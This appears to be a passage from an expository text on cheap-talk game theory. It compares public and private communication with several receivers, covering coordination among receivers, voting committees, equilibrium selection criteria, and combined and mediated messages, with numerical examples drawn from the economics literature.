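Mutual subversion becomes possible because each receiver's gains can now include a negative number, so the sums can be negative in both states.

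Suppose a firm with offices in the north and the south has signed a contract to build a factory in one of the two regions. Each regional government subsidises the firm's local office unless it is more than three-quarters sure that the factory is going to the other region. A subsidy is worth 1 to the firm in the region that gets the factory and 3 in the other, where the office is struggling. The firm's gains from revealing the truth are (1, −3) with the northern government and (−3, 1) with the southern one, where the first number in each pair applies if the factory is going north and the second if it is going south.

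When the firm deals with it in private, the northern government can take silence to mean that the factory is going south, and refuse the subsidy. A firm building in the north then shows the contract and gets 1, while a firm building in the south gets nothing whether or not it shows the contract. The northern government therefore learns where the factory is going, and the southern government can learn this in the same way.

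In public, showing the contract brings the firm 1 in total, and it can always do better by staying silent in at least one of the two states:

- If both governments take silence to mean "south", the southern government pays. A firm building in the north gets 3 by staying silent.
- If they take it to mean "north", a firm building in the south gets 3 by staying silent.
- If silence leaves them unsure, both pay, and the firm gets 4 wherever it is building.

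Full disclosure is therefore impossible in public. If the two locations are equally likely, there is an equilibrium in which the firm stays silent and gets 4, compared with 1 if it reveals the truth to each government in private. Koessler shows that the sender always does better in public under mutual subversion. In other cases, the sender may prefer either channel.

Koessler also stresses the requirement that receivers hold a common belief. In the example, if the northern government took silence to mean "south" while the southern government took it to mean "north", neither would pay, so the firm would show its contract to both. The governments' payoffs matter too. If each paid only when it was more than three-quarters sure of getting the factory, a silence that left both unsure would bring the firm nothing, so the firm would disclose in public.

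## Receivers whose choices affect one another

Receivers often care about one another's choices, unlike the two governments in the last example. A firm may want to enter a market only if its rivals stay out, and a supplier may want to invest in a new part only if other suppliers do too. Such a receiver has to judge the state and predict what the others will do after hearing the same message.

### Solving the receivers' game first

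After each message, the receivers play a game among themselves, so the analysis takes two steps. The analyst first finds the equilibria of the receivers' game for every belief that a message could produce. She then calculates the sender's payoffs and checks his truth-telling conditions. If the receivers' game has several equilibria, a payoff such as U(H, L) has several possible values.

Suppose a firm knows whether an old or a new technical standard would work better for its next product, and two suppliers each choose a standard. If they choose the same one, each earns 2 when it is the better standard and 1 when it is the worse. If they choose differently, they earn nothing. The firm earns the average of the suppliers' earnings, so all three want the same outcome.

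Suppose also that the suppliers believe the firm, and that both use the old standard if the firm says the old one is better. If the firm says the new one is better, the suppliers' game has three equilibria: both switch, both stay with the old standard, or each switches with probability 1/3. In the last case, a supplier expects 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 from switching and 1 × 2/3 = 2/3 from staying, so she is indifferent. The table shows what the firm earns when the new standard really is better.

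| Suppliers' response to "new is better" | Firm tells the truth | Firm says "old is better" | Is the truth credible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both switch | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Both stay | 1 | 1 | Yes, but it changes nothing |
| Each switches with probability 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | No |

In the last row, the firm hides the advantage of the new standard, even though it has no conflict of interest with its suppliers, because telling them would often lead them to choose different standards. The analyst therefore has to specify which equilibrium the receivers will play before applying the truth-telling test.

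*Cheap Talk with Multiple Strategically Interacting Audiences* (Li and Peeters, 2016) gives a similar example, in which a radio station wants traffic to flow. If every driver would leave the main road on hearing of a two-hour jam, and so jam the side road, but only some would leave on hearing of a one-hour jam, the station does better to understate the delay.

Vagueness can also help receivers coordinate. Li and Peeters describe an experiment by Agranov and Schotter in which some ways of coordinating paid one receiver more than the other. A vague message hid this inequality, and receivers who thought the payoffs were equal on average more easily settled on the same choice.

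### Why it matters that everyone has heard

A receiver who sees a public message learns something about both the state and what the other receivers believe. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, work out how much difference this makes. In their model, many people each choose a number, which they want to be close to the state θ (with weight 1 − r) and to the numbers the others choose (with weight r). Everyone sees the same public signal, which equals θ plus a random error, and each person also has a private signal with its own error. The signals are noisy but honest, so the model covers how receivers use public information, not whether to believe it.

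A signal's precision is 1 divided by the variance of its error. If the public signal has precision α and each private signal has precision β, the best estimate of θ puts a weight of α/(α + β) on the public signal. In equilibrium, people give it a larger weight:

α/(α + (1 − r)β).

Suppose the two precisions are equal, r is 1/2, the public signal is 0 and one person's private signal is 10. Her best estimate of θ is 5. But she knows the others have also seen the 0, so she expects their estimates to average only 2.5. She expects their estimates of one another's estimates to average 1.25, and so on towards 0. She therefore chooses 3.3 instead of 5.

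Morris and Shin call this overreaction, although everyone in the model is rational. Its cost is that any error in the public signal moves everybody in the same direction. In their model, what one person gains by matching the others is someone else's loss, so welfare depends only on how close people are to θ. The average squared distance is

(α + (1 − r)²β)/(α + (1 − r)β)².

With r at 0.75 and β at 1, this gives:

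| Precision of the public signal | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0 (no public signal) | 1 |
| 0.125 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.68 |

A poor public signal can therefore be worse than none, but only under quite narrow conditions. Making the public signal more precise does harm only if α/β is below (2r − 1)(1 − r), which is never more than 1/8. Having no public signal is better only if α/β is below 2r − 1, so the public signal must be less precise than each person's private one. The warning applies to a public body that knows less than its listeners do. The model can equally be used to defend publication, as a later reply that shares their main title, *Social Value of Public Information*, argues.

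Morris and Shin mention a case in which officials did worry about noise. Australia moved from monthly to quarterly trade figures because errors in the monthly ones were making financial markets too volatile.

The effect reverses if receivers want to act differently from one another. They then give too much weight to their private signals, because relying on the public one would lead them all to the same action.

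### Two firms that might enter a market

Li and Peeters study receivers of this second kind. An incumbent firm knows whether a market is small, medium or large, and announces a size to two possible entrants. The three sizes are equally likely. The entrants then decide simultaneously whether to enter. Every active firm, including the incumbent, earns

4 + 2(c − m),

where c is the market's capacity and m is the number of active firms. A firm that stays out earns 4.

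| Market | Capacity | Entrant's profit if alone | Entrant's profit if both enter | Incumbent's profit with 0, 1 or 2 entrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.5 | 3 | 1 | 5, 3, 1 |
| Medium | 2.5 | 5 | 3 | 7, 5, 3 |
| Large | 4 | 8 | 6 | 10, 8, 6 |

If the entrants know the market's size, both stay out of a small market and both enter a large one. A medium market has room for only one of them, and its game has three equilibria. In two of these, one firm enters and the other stays out. In the third, each firm enters with probability 1/2.

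If they know nothing, they expect a capacity of (1.5 + 2.5 + 4)/3, or 8/3. Suppose one of them thinks the other will enter with probability p. If it enters, it expects 2 + p active firms, and so a profit of

4 + 2(8/3 − 2 − p) = 4 + 2(2/3 − p).

This equals 4, the payoff from staying out, when p is 2/3. In the symmetric equilibrium, each firm therefore enters with probability 2/3. The same calculation works after any message. If the message leads the entrants to expect a capacity between 2 and 3, each enters with probability equal to the expected capacity minus 2.

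No message about the market's size is credible, because each entrant costs the incumbent 2 whatever the size is, so the incumbent always prefers the message that brings in the fewest firms. If the entrants believed its announcements, an incumbent in a large market would say "small" and earn 10 instead of 6. In equilibrium, every message it uses must therefore lead to the same expected number of entrants.

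Li and Peeters conclude that messages convey nothing, with one small exception. If the entrants have a way of settling which of them goes in alone, the incumbent can truthfully say whether the market is medium, because exactly one firm enters whichever answer it gives.

All three firms would be better off if the incumbent could commit to honesty. Its average profit would rise from 4.67 to 5.33, and each potential entrant's from 4 to 4.67. Full information would reduce the average number of firms that enter from 4/3 to 1, since it would keep both potential entrants out of small markets.

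### What happened in the laboratory

Li and Peeters tested these predictions in 2012 with 216 students at Maastricht University. The students played fifty rounds in groups of twelve. Five groups played with full information, five with none, and eight with an incumbent who could announce a size. In every round, the software formed new sets of three players and reassigned the roles, which made it hard to build a reputation. The instructions used neutral labels and did not mention firms or markets. Li and Peeters paid each student for three randomly chosen rounds.

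They counted entry as efficient if no firm entered a small market, one entered a medium market and two entered a large one.

| | Full information | No information | Cheap talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient entry, small market | 0.98 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Efficient entry, medium market | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Efficient entry, large market | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Efficient entry, overall | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
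| Overall prediction | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Incumbent's average payoff | 5.44 | 5.29 | 5.24 |
| Entrant's average payoff | 4.69 | 4.11 | 4.14 |

Talk improved entry in large markets, but overall neither efficiency nor payoffs differed significantly from the treatment with no information.

Yet the messages did contain some truth, as in experiments where receivers do not affect one another. Incumbents announced the true market size 43% of the time, and each announcement was most common when it was true. Li and Peeters estimate that the pattern matches a population in which about 14% of incumbents always tell the truth and the rest ignore the market's size. Entrants entered more often when the announced market was larger. The last column of the next table shows how often they would have entered in the symmetric equilibrium, given how the incumbents actually behaved.

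| Message | Share of messages | Actual entry rate | Equilibrium entry rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Small" | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| "Medium" | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| "Large" | 0.13 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

Talk failed mainly because the incumbents' messages contained too little information. "Small" and "medium" meant almost the same thing, and incumbents seldom said "large". Li and Peeters blame the entrants' caution, and the entrants were cautious. With no information, they entered only 51% of the time instead of 67%. But if they had used the equilibrium rates in the table, entry would have been efficient about 35% of the time, hardly more than the 34% observed. They would also have earned only about 4, because at those rates entering is worth no more than staying out.

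Some lies helped the entrants. When the market was medium and the incumbent called it small, the entrants entered less often and interfered with each other less, so all three players earned more on average. About a quarter of the lies overstated the market's size, which hurt everyone. Li and Peeters found little sign that these lies came from players who had just been cheated or disbelieved. They suggest that some players may have wanted to avoid looking like selfish liars, but they did not test this directly.

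### Persuading a group that votes

Voting also links the receivers, because one member's vote matters only if the others are divided. If all three members of a committee expect the other two to reject a project, rejecting it is an equilibrium even if they all like it. Analysts usually exclude this outcome by assuming that each member votes as if her vote were decisive.

Under majority rule, a sender needs to persuade only a majority, which can consist of different people in different states of the world. Suppose a project will damage one of three districts and benefit the other two, and only an expert knows which one it will damage. Each district has one voter, who loses 3 if her district is damaged and gains 1 otherwise. With no information, each voter expects a payoff of (1 + 1 − 3)/3 = −1/3, so all three reject the project.

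The expert wants the project to pass. If he names the district that will suffer, the other two voters approve. Since the project passes whichever district he names, he has no reason to lie. But the project now always passes, so before he speaks each voter can expect to lose 1/3, whereas she would expect to lose nothing if he stayed silent. A voter who decided alone would never face this problem, because she would have no reason to believe an expert who always wanted approval.

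*Expert advice to a voting body* (Schnakenberg 2015) shows that experts can manipulate votes in this way under a broad class of voting rules, leaving every voter worse off. Schnakenberg attributes the problem to the instability of collective choice. In the example, each announcement creates a different majority. A unanimity rule would protect the voters, because the district that stood to lose would veto the project. His follow-up, *The downsides of information transmission and voting*, considers several remedies that would still let useful information through. *Expert Captured Democracies*, by Chakraborty, Ghosh and Roy, finds that institutions also help determine whether voters in elections benefit from a biased expert's public cheap talk.

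A sender with evidence can use one committee member's approval to persuade another. Caillaud and Tirole (2007), in *Consensus building*, study a sponsor who decides which committee members receive a detailed report on his project. A member who makes the effort to read it learns whether the project is good for her. They contrast their model with Farrell and Gibbons's, in which the receivers do not make a joint decision.

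Suppose a sponsor's project needs the approval of two members. Each will gain or lose 1 from the project, and reading the report lowers a member's payoff by 0.1. The first member has a 60% chance of gaining and the second a 40% chance, and the first gains whenever the second does. If the first reads the report and approves, the second's chance of gaining rises to 0.4/0.6, or 67%. She then votes yes without reading it, so the project passes 60% of the time. If the second member were deciding alone, the sponsor would have to let her read the report, and the project would pass only 40% of the time.

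Caillaud and Tirole call this a persuasion cascade. It works only if the first member's approval is good news for the second, so it cannot happen if their interests are unrelated.

A stronger supporter can be less useful to the sponsor. If the first member's chance of gaining were 85%, her approval would raise the second's chance only to 47%, so the second member would have to read the report herself and the sponsor's chance of success would fall back to 40%. A first member with a 95% chance of gaining would not bother to read the report.

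### Speaking at home and abroad

When a leader speaks about a dispute with another country, the foreign government listens in order to predict what the leader's own voters will do. Suppose the leader knows whether a war would be costly or cheap, and voters decide whether to compromise or stand firm. The leader wants what is best for them. Their payoffs are:

| Voters' choice | Foreign government compromises | Foreign government stands firm |
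|---|---|---|
| Compromise | 2 | 0 |
| Stand firm, if war is costly | 1 | −1 |
| Stand firm, if war is cheap | 3 | 1 |

Voters should compromise if the cost of war is high and stand firm if it is low, whatever the foreign government does. The foreign government does not care about the cost itself. It compromises if it expects the voters to compromise, and otherwise stands firm.

The leader would tell the voters the truth in private. In public, when war is cheap, saying so makes both sides stand firm, which gives the voters 1. If he says "costly" instead and both sides believe him, they compromise and the voters get 2. He would therefore say "costly" in either state, and nobody would learn anything. This is subversion, although the leader doesn't want to exploit his voters. He would mislead them only to change what the foreign government expects them to do. If a cheap war gave the voters 2.5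 instead of 1, he could speak honestly in public.

Levy and Razin (2004), in *It Takes Two*, explain why democracies rarely fight one another. Their cheap-talk model combines private information with a conflict in which the two sides' choices reinforce each other. In the model, a dispute is most likely to end peacefully if both countries are democracies, but a dispute between a democracy and a non-democracy need not end peacefully more often than one between two non-democracies. A test of the theory therefore has to compare pairs of countries, and could find support even if democracies were no more peaceful than other countries in general.

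A foreign leader can also influence coordination among another country's citizens. In many models of revolt, precise public information about a regime's strength allows two equilibria, one in which citizens rebel and one in which they do not. Malis and Smith (2022) study a foreign power whose diplomatic support for a regime acts as a public signal of its strength. They find that the foreign power's strategic choice of this signal greatly affects how definite the model's predictions are.

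### When the speakers also act

In some groups, everyone is both a sender and a receiver. Dai and Merotto (2026), in *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, study games in which each player knows her own type, and the players all speak publicly at the same time and then choose actions. The players' types are independent, their payoffs are quadratic, and each wants to take a higher action if the others do. Dai and Merotto prove that a speaker's public messages can lead the others to at most two different estimates of her type.

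The speaker never prefers a middling statement, because she adjusts her own action to what the others do. The adjustment increases her gain when their actions move in her favour and reduces her loss when they move against her. Suppose changing the others' estimate by s is worth 0.2s + s² to her. Changes of −1, 0 and 1 are then worth 0.8, 0 and 1.2, so she chooses 1. A speaker whose type makes the change worth −0.2s + s² chooses −1, and no type chooses 0. In Crawford and Sobel's model, by contrast, the sender wants an action that matches the state, so a middling statement is best in a middling state.

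Public talk often cannot credibly convey even two different estimates. If firms compete on price and each knows only its own demand, every firm gains when its rivals charge more, as long as prices exceed costs. Each firm would therefore make whatever claim raised its rivals' prices most, so public talk is uninformative.

A mediator who collects reports and gives each firm a private recommendation can sometimes do better, because he can reward a firm for admitting that its demand is low by telling it more about its rivals. Public talk offers no such reward, because a firm hears the same messages from its rivals whatever it says. Dai and Merotto find that even a mediator cannot help if the firms' private information is about their costs rather than their demand.

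## Which equilibrium to expect, and when the sender prefers silence

Receivers can believe a claim that passes the truth-telling test, but they may not, because cheap talk always has a pooling equilibrium too, whether the sender speaks in public or in private. With two receivers, the sender may also do better by staying silent, even when they would believe him.

### When saying nothing pays more

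This cannot happen with one receiver who has only two actions. Farrell and Gibbons point out that in a separating equilibrium the sender can bring about either action by choosing what to say. If he reveals nothing, the receiver still takes one of those two actions, so the sender does at least as well by speaking.

Two receivers, however, may respond to silence in a way that no honest statement would produce. Farrell and Gibbons's example is a boss who knows which of two candidates he will promote. Each candidate must decide now whether to stay or take another job. Suppose each gains 3 by staying if she will be promoted, and 1 by leaving if she will not. Let π be the probability that the first candidate will be promoted. If the boss says nothing, she stays if 3π ≥ 1 − π, or π ≥ 1/4, and the second candidate stays if π ≤ 3/4. Both therefore stay if π is between 1/4 and 3/4.

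The boss wants to keep both candidates. Keeping the one he will promote is worth 5 to him, and keeping the other is worth 2. The table shows his gains from telling the truth relative to a successful lie, which would drive away the candidate he wants to promote and keep the other. These gains are (5, −2) with the first candidate and (−2, 5) with the second. They sum to 3 whichever candidate he will promote, so this is mutual discipline, and the candidates can believe a public announcement.

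| π | What uninformed candidates do | Silence, if he will promote the first | Silence, if he will promote the second | Honesty, in either state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | First leaves, second stays | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1/4 to 3/4 | Both stay | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Above 3/4 | First stays, second leaves | 3 | 0 | 3 |

In the middle row, the sender prefers silence whichever candidate he has chosen. The candidates would rather know his choice. If π is 1/2, each expects a payoff of 1.5 without the information and 2 with it.

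Farrell and Gibbons call a game "coherent" if the uninformed receivers both act as if the same state were true, and "incoherent" if one acts as if the state were 1 and the other as if it were 2. A receiver who gains x₁ from the right action in state 1 and x₂ in state 2 switches actions when the probability of state 1 is x₂/(x₁ + x₂). The game is incoherent if the prior lies between the two receivers' switching points, which are 1/4 and 3/4 here. The candidates are both rational and hold the same belief, but they worry about different mistakes. In a coherent game, the argument for one receiver still applies, and the sender never prefers silence to a credible public statement.

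The firm with a union and bond-raters is in the same position as the boss when the probability of high profits is between 1/2 and 3/4. If it stays silent, the raters upgrade it and the union accepts a wage freeze, so its payoff in either state is 2 higher than if it were honest.

Incoherence can also hurt the sender. Suppose the raters upgraded the firm only if they put the chance of high profits above 3/4, while the union pressed for a raise if it put that chance above 1/2. If both put the chance at 0.6, a silent firm would get neither the upgrade nor the freeze. Its payoff would be −2 in either state, compared with 3 for telling the truth.

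Under one-sided discipline, the sender may prefer silence in one state but not in both. For example, the firm that will open a shop in one of two towns might have gains from honesty of (4, 4) with its supplier and (−3, −1) with its rival. If, without information, the supplier prepares for the first town and the rival heads for the second, the firm gets 4 from silence and 1 from honesty when it is bound for the first town, and −1 from silence and 3 from honesty when it is bound for the second. If the probability of the first town is above 4/7, a firm that has not yet chosen expects to do better if nobody learns its plans.

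### Believing an unexpected statement

Whether such a firm can keep quiet once it has chosen depends on what the others would infer from an unexpected announcement. Standard tests for costly signals, such as the intuitive criterion of Cho and Kreps, restrict what receivers may infer from signals that no type uses. Lai and Lim (2018), in *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games*, explain that these tests cannot rule out any outcome of cheap talk because the sender can randomly substitute unused messages for one already in use, so that no message is unexpected.

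Farrell (1993), in *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games*, starts instead from the fact that people share a language. They understand a new statement, or "neologism", in its ordinary sense, and have only to decide whether to believe it. A statement that the state belongs to some set K is credible if it meets two conditions:

- Every type in K would do strictly better than in the equilibrium if the receivers believed the statement.
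- No type outside K would.

An equilibrium is neologism-proof if no credible neologism exists.

Suppose the first candidate is 90% likely to get the promotion, and everyone expects the boss to say nothing. The first candidate stays and the second leaves. A boss who plans to promote the second gets 0, but would get 3 if he told the candidates and they believed him. He can point out that a boss who plans to promote the first would have no reason to make this claim, since he gets 3 from silence and would get 0 from the lie. The candidates should therefore believe him, so the pooling equilibrium fails the test.

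Farrell and Gibbons prove that this happens in every coherent game with two actions per receiver and a separating equilibrium, apart from borderline cases. The separating equilibrium passes the test, and they expect the players to use it, partly because everyone prefers it and so has no reason to prevent such a speech.

If the two candidates are equally likely to get the promotion, the boss doesn't want to make the speech, and pooling is neologism-proof. The honest equilibrium now fails if he can say "I'm not going to tell you". Both types of boss would want the candidates to believe that this reveals nothing, because each type would then get 5 instead of 3. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that such a boss might refuse to discuss the promotion in public but be willing to talk to each candidate alone, where nothing he says can be informative.

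The firm with the shop cannot keep quiet in the same way. If it is going to the second town, it gains by saying so, but the same announcement would reduce its payoff from 4 to 0 if it were going to the first. The announcement is therefore credible, and once firms going to the second town make it, silence reveals that a firm is going to the first. The firm might have liked to commit to silence before choosing a town, but it has no way to do so.

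The same reasoning applies whenever at least one receiver would believe the sender in private and no gain is exactly zero. So when honest public talk is possible, silence can pass the test only if there is mutual discipline and the game is incoherent.

### Where neologism-proofness goes wrong

Silence can satisfy the criterion even when everyone dislikes it. The firm in the earlier example gets neither an upgrade nor a freeze if it says nothing. If its audiences would believe "high", a firm with high profits would gain by saying it, but so would a firm with low profits, whose payoff would rise from −2 to 0. "High" is therefore not credible, and neither is "low". Silence therefore satisfies the criterion, although the firm and both its audiences would prefer the truth.

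Announcement-proofness, a later criterion, avoids this problem. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) explains that neologism-proofness considers a switch to only one new message, while announcement-proofness lets the types who switch use several. If firms with high profits said "high" and those with low profits said "low", each would get 3 and neither type would gain by using the other's word.

Neologism-proofness can also reject a game's only equilibrium. Suppose the rival would cost the shop-opening firm 6 in the first town instead of 3, so that honest public talk is impossible. Everyone still expects silence, and the supplier and the rival still guess different towns. A firm opening in the second town would gain by announcing it, while a firm opening in the first would still prefer silence, which is worth 4. The announcement is therefore credible under the criterion, and the silent equilibrium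 fails. But if the others believed the announcement, they would take silence to mean the first town. Silence would then be worth −2, and a firm opening in the first town would also announce the second.

The mistake is to give the new statement a meaning without changing the meaning of silence. It also affects Crawford and Sobel's model, and Lai and Lim note that no equilibrium in the usual version is neologism-proof. If the civil servant faces regions with an average bias of 0.3, he can tell them nothing about the flood risk, and the average budget is 0.8. When the risk is below about 0.73, he would like to say so, because that would lower the average budget to 0.67. When the risk is higher, he prefers a budget of 0.8. The statement therefore counts as credible. But if he made it whenever it was true, silence would raise the average budget to 1.17, and he would often want to make the statement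 when it was false.

Goltsman and Pavlov show that, before the sender knows the state, the sender and both receivers prefer the most informative public equilibrium to any other public equilibrium. The boss's reason for silence therefore does not arise in this model, at least at that stage.

### Silence as a third option

The boss prefers silence because it produces a third outcome, in which both candidates stay. A sender can also gain from silence when a single receiver has three actions. In an article also called *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) describe a job applicant who knows which of two tasks needs doing. An employer can hire her for either task or as a manager who will choose between them.

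| | Applicant's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Hired for the right task | 2 | 5 |
| Hired for the wrong task | 1 | −2 |
| Hired as manager | 3 | 3 |

An employer that thinks the tasks equally likely makes her a manager. In another equilibrium she reveals the right task and gets 2, but Farrell and Rabin find this implausible because the employer would have to interpret every possible remark, including "I won't tell you", as naming one of the tasks. They therefore reject the general rule that people will reveal as much as their incentives allow. Farrell and Gibbons also warn that with three actions per receiver, choosing among equilibria is as complicated as in the incoherent case.

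Lai and Lim tested this reasoning with one receiver. In one of their games, the sender got 30 if the receiver learned nothing and 20 if she learned the truth, in either of two states. When the sender could only name a state, truthful claims led to the receiver's best action 66% of the time. When he could also say "I won't tell you", the figure fell to 21%.

In a second game, the sender earned 50 from silence in one state and 10 in the other, and still earned 20 from honesty. "I won't tell you" is not credible there, because only one type wants the receiver to treat it as uninformative. Adding this message reduced the figure from 55% to 39%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The results support the prediction that a refusal to speak does more damage when both types prefer it. But senders who stood to lose by refusing still did so 31% of the time, so the criterion describes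 a tendency at best.

### Why an uninformative equilibrium can be useful

Many writers on cheap talk have looked for a rule that always selects the most informative equilibrium. Goltsman and Pavlov give a reason not to apply such a rule when the sender speaks more than once. Suppose he makes a public statement and then talks to the receivers privately. If everyone expects the private talk to be uninformative after a certain public statement, he has less reason to make that statement. This can remove a temptation to lie in public, so that the receivers learn more overall.

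The later silence needs no enforcement, because it is always an equilibrium for receivers to ignore the sender. Requiring the most informative equilibrium at every stage would end that silence, and receivers would then lose their reason to believe the public statement.

### Comparing whole equilibria

In *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*, Zeng (2025) compares complete equilibria rather than changing the meaning of one message in isolation. One equilibrium is more "persuasive" than another if it contains a message that every type who sends it there would eventually want to use. At least one of these types must gain immediately by switching. Others may at first prefer the old equilibrium, but as types leave it, the receiver reinterprets the remaining messages. The types still there must then do no better by staying. The process resembles the unravelling of silence when a seller can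 prove quality.

In Spence's example, the criterion selects separation if low types make up more than half of all workers, and pooling with no education otherwise. It therefore selects pooling when separation would leave both types worse off. The intuitive criterion selects separation no matter how rare low types are.

Zeng also applies persuasiveness to cheap talk. In a game where either type of sender gets a payoff of 2 from silence and 1 from revealing his type, persuasiveness selects silence. It also keeps a pooling equilibrium that neologism-proofness rejects even though it is the game's only equilibrium. But persuasiveness does not single out the most informative equilibrium in Crawford and Sobel's model, and in some games each equilibrium is less persuasive than another, so none is the most persuasive.

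The definition assumes one receiver and refers to her best response to each message. If messages are public and receivers do not care about one another's actions, the natural extension is to replace that response with a list of each receiver's best response to their shared belief. Persuasiveness would then favour silence for the boss when the candidates are equally likely to get the promotion, and honesty for the firm that would get neither an upgrade nor a freeze by staying silent. Both results also require the receivers to change their interpretations together. If one candidate thought the boss's silence meant nothing and the other took it as bad news, the second would leave.

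The extension is harder when receivers' choices affect one another, as with the two suppliers choosing a technical standard, because the analyst must first specify how the receivers respond to each message. With private messages, the receivers would also no longer share a belief. Zeng leaves open whether the criterion can be extended to games with several players and stages.

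## Choosing between public, private and combined messages

A sender who can choose his channel has to compare what each receiver would believe if he spoke publicly with what she would believe if he spoke privately. The table shows which channel is better for the sender in each of the five cases, excluding equilibria in which he randomises.

| Case | Two states | State that varies by degree |
|---|---|---|
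| Communication with both | No difference | Depends on the biases |
| One-sided discipline | Depends on what the second receiver does if she learns nothing | Public if the larger bias is not far above 1/4, otherwise private |
| Subversion | Private | Private |
| Mutual discipline | Public, unless he prefers silence | Public |
| No communication | No difference | No difference |

Farrell and Gibbons expect the players to settle on a channel in which the truth is credible, because in a coherent game they all prefer such a channel. This reasoning holds for mutual discipline and subversion, but in one-sided discipline the players may disagree. For instance, the firm about to open a shop gets 1 from a public announcement if it is going to the first town and 3 if it is going to the second. If it tells only its supplier, and its uninformed rival goes to the first town, the firm gets 1 and 4 respectively.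 The firm therefore prefers to speak privately, while the rival prefers a public announcement.

Goltsman and Pavlov find that when the state varies by degree, private talk is at least as good as public talk if the receivers' average bias is large. Public talk is better if the average bias is small and the receivers' biases are far apart.

### Speaking in public first and in private afterwards

The civil servant who advises two regions on flood risk could make a statement to both and then talk to each privately. Combining the channels can't make his best equilibrium worse, since the regions can always ignore one of the two stages. Goltsman and Pavlov show that combining them can improve it.

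Suppose the first region has no bias and the second has a bias of 1/4. Private talk would then inform only the first region, and public talk would reveal only whether the risk is below or above 0.75. There is also an equilibrium that uses both channels:

1. He tells both regions whether the risk is below or above 0.732.
2. If it is above, he gives the first region the exact figure in private. The second region learns nothing more.
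3. If it is below, neither region learns anything more.

After "below", the first region spends 0.366 and the second spends 0.616. After "above", the first region spends exactly what the risk requires and the second spends 1.116. If the risk is 0.732, the civil servant loses 0.147 with either message, so 0.732 is the right cutoff.

| Channel | First region's expected loss | Second region's expected loss | Civil servant's expected payoff |
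|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 0 | 0.083 | −0.146 |
| Public | 0.036 | 0.036 | −0.135 |
| Combined | 0.033 | 0.034 | −0.129 |

Both regions do better than they would with public talk alone, although the first would still prefer private talk.

The public stage works by preventing him from falsely telling the second region alone that the risk is low. Suppose the risk is 0.8. If he could send each region a separate message, he would give the first the exact figure and tell the second "below". The second would then spend 0.616 instead of 1.116, and his loss would fall from 0.10 to 0.03. He would do the same at any risk between 0.732 and 0.866, so the second region could not believe him. But when the statement is public, the first region also hears "below" and spends only 0.366, which raises his loss to 0.22.

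This depends on the first region ignoring him after "below". If it kept listening, he could say "below" in public and correct the figure in private, and the lie would not hurt him. But he and the first region want exactly the same budget, so at that point both would gain from talking further. Goltsman and Pavlov acknowledge that some people may find such a silence unnatural.

Goltsman and Pavlov prove that some combined equilibrium beats the best public one whenever one receiver's bias is close enough to zero and the other's is between 0 and 1/2 in absolute value. Combining messages does not always beat sending only private ones. With biases of 0 and 1/8, for instance, private messages are the best possible arrangement. In Farrell and Gibbons's two-state model, Goltsman and Pavlov found no combined equilibrium that improved on both public and private messages alone.

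### Treating identical receivers differently

Now suppose both regions have a bias of 1/4, so neither channel can convey anything by itself. The civil servant can still convey information if he first says in public whether the risk is extreme or middling. If it is extreme, he then tells only the first region which extreme it is.

| Risk | Public statement | First region's budget | Second region's budget |
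|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.021 | "Extreme" | 0.26 | 0.99 |
| 0.021 to 0.932 | "Middling" | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Above 0.932 | "Extreme" | 1.22 | 0.99 |

His expected payoff is −0.266, compared with −0.292 if he conveys nothing. The regions' expected losses are 0.063 and 0.078, so even the region that hears less is better off than if it learned nothing, when its expected loss would be 0.083.

Suppose the risk is 0.3. If he tells the truth, both regions spend 0.73 and he loses 0.36. He would like the first region to think the risk is very low and spend 0.26, but he would have to say "extreme" in public first. The second region knows an extreme risk is high about three-quarters of the time, so it would spend 0.99, and his loss would rise to 0.48. With separate private messages, he could tell the first region "very low" and the second "middling", which would reduce his loss to 0.18.

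If he also told the second region which extreme it was, the arrangement would break down, because his message would then be a public report with three intervals. In some settings, the sender has no private channel to one of the receivers. Goltsman and Pavlov give the example of a firm that can meet privately with its lender but not with its many shareholders. The firm asks for a meeting only when business is very good or very bad. The shareholders see that the meeting is happening but do not know what the firm says in it.

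An equilibrium of this kind exists whenever one receiver's bias is close enough to zero, however biased the other is. A very biased receiver can therefore learn something even when the other receiver has no opposite bias to offset hers. Goltsman and Pavlov do not claim that the sender generally prefers these equilibria to simpler ones.

### A mediator who adds noise

The sender could also report the state in confidence to a neutral mediator, who then recommends an action to each receiver. The mediator has no other information about the state and cannot make anyone follow her advice. By the revelation principle, a suitable mediator can reproduce the outcome of any other way of talking, so no form of talk can do better than the best mediated outcome.

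With both biases at 1/4, the best rule for the civil servant is:

- If he reports a risk above 5/6, the mediator recommends a budget of 1 to each region.
- If he reports a risk below 5/6, she recommends 1 with probability 1/10 and 2/3 with probability 9/10.

The 2008 working paper gives the last budget as 5/12, which is the average risk below 5/6 without the region's bias of 1/4. Adding the bias gives 2/3, which matches the formula in the published article.

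A region that hears "1" knows that the risk is probably above 5/6 but may be lower. It expects a risk of 3/4 and, with its bias, wants to spend 1. If the mediator added no noise, the region would expect 11/12 and spend 7/6. A civil servant who knew that the risk was just above 5/6 would then report a lower one, because the region would spend 2/3, which is closer than 7/6 to what he wants. With the noise, 2/3 and 1 are equally far from 5/6, so he has no reason to lie.

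The noise helps because it changes what the regions infer from a recommendation of 1. In the working paper, Goltsman and Pavlov instead attribute the benefit to the sender's dislike of the gamble that follows a low report, but in this example the gamble does not deter anyone. A high report always leads to 1 and a low report sometimes does, so the sender's choice depends only on whether 1 or 2/3 is closer to the true risk.

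The civil servant's expected payoff under this rule is −0.25, compared with −0.266 in the combined equilibrium. If the two biases were identical and at least 1/2, even a mediator could not help.

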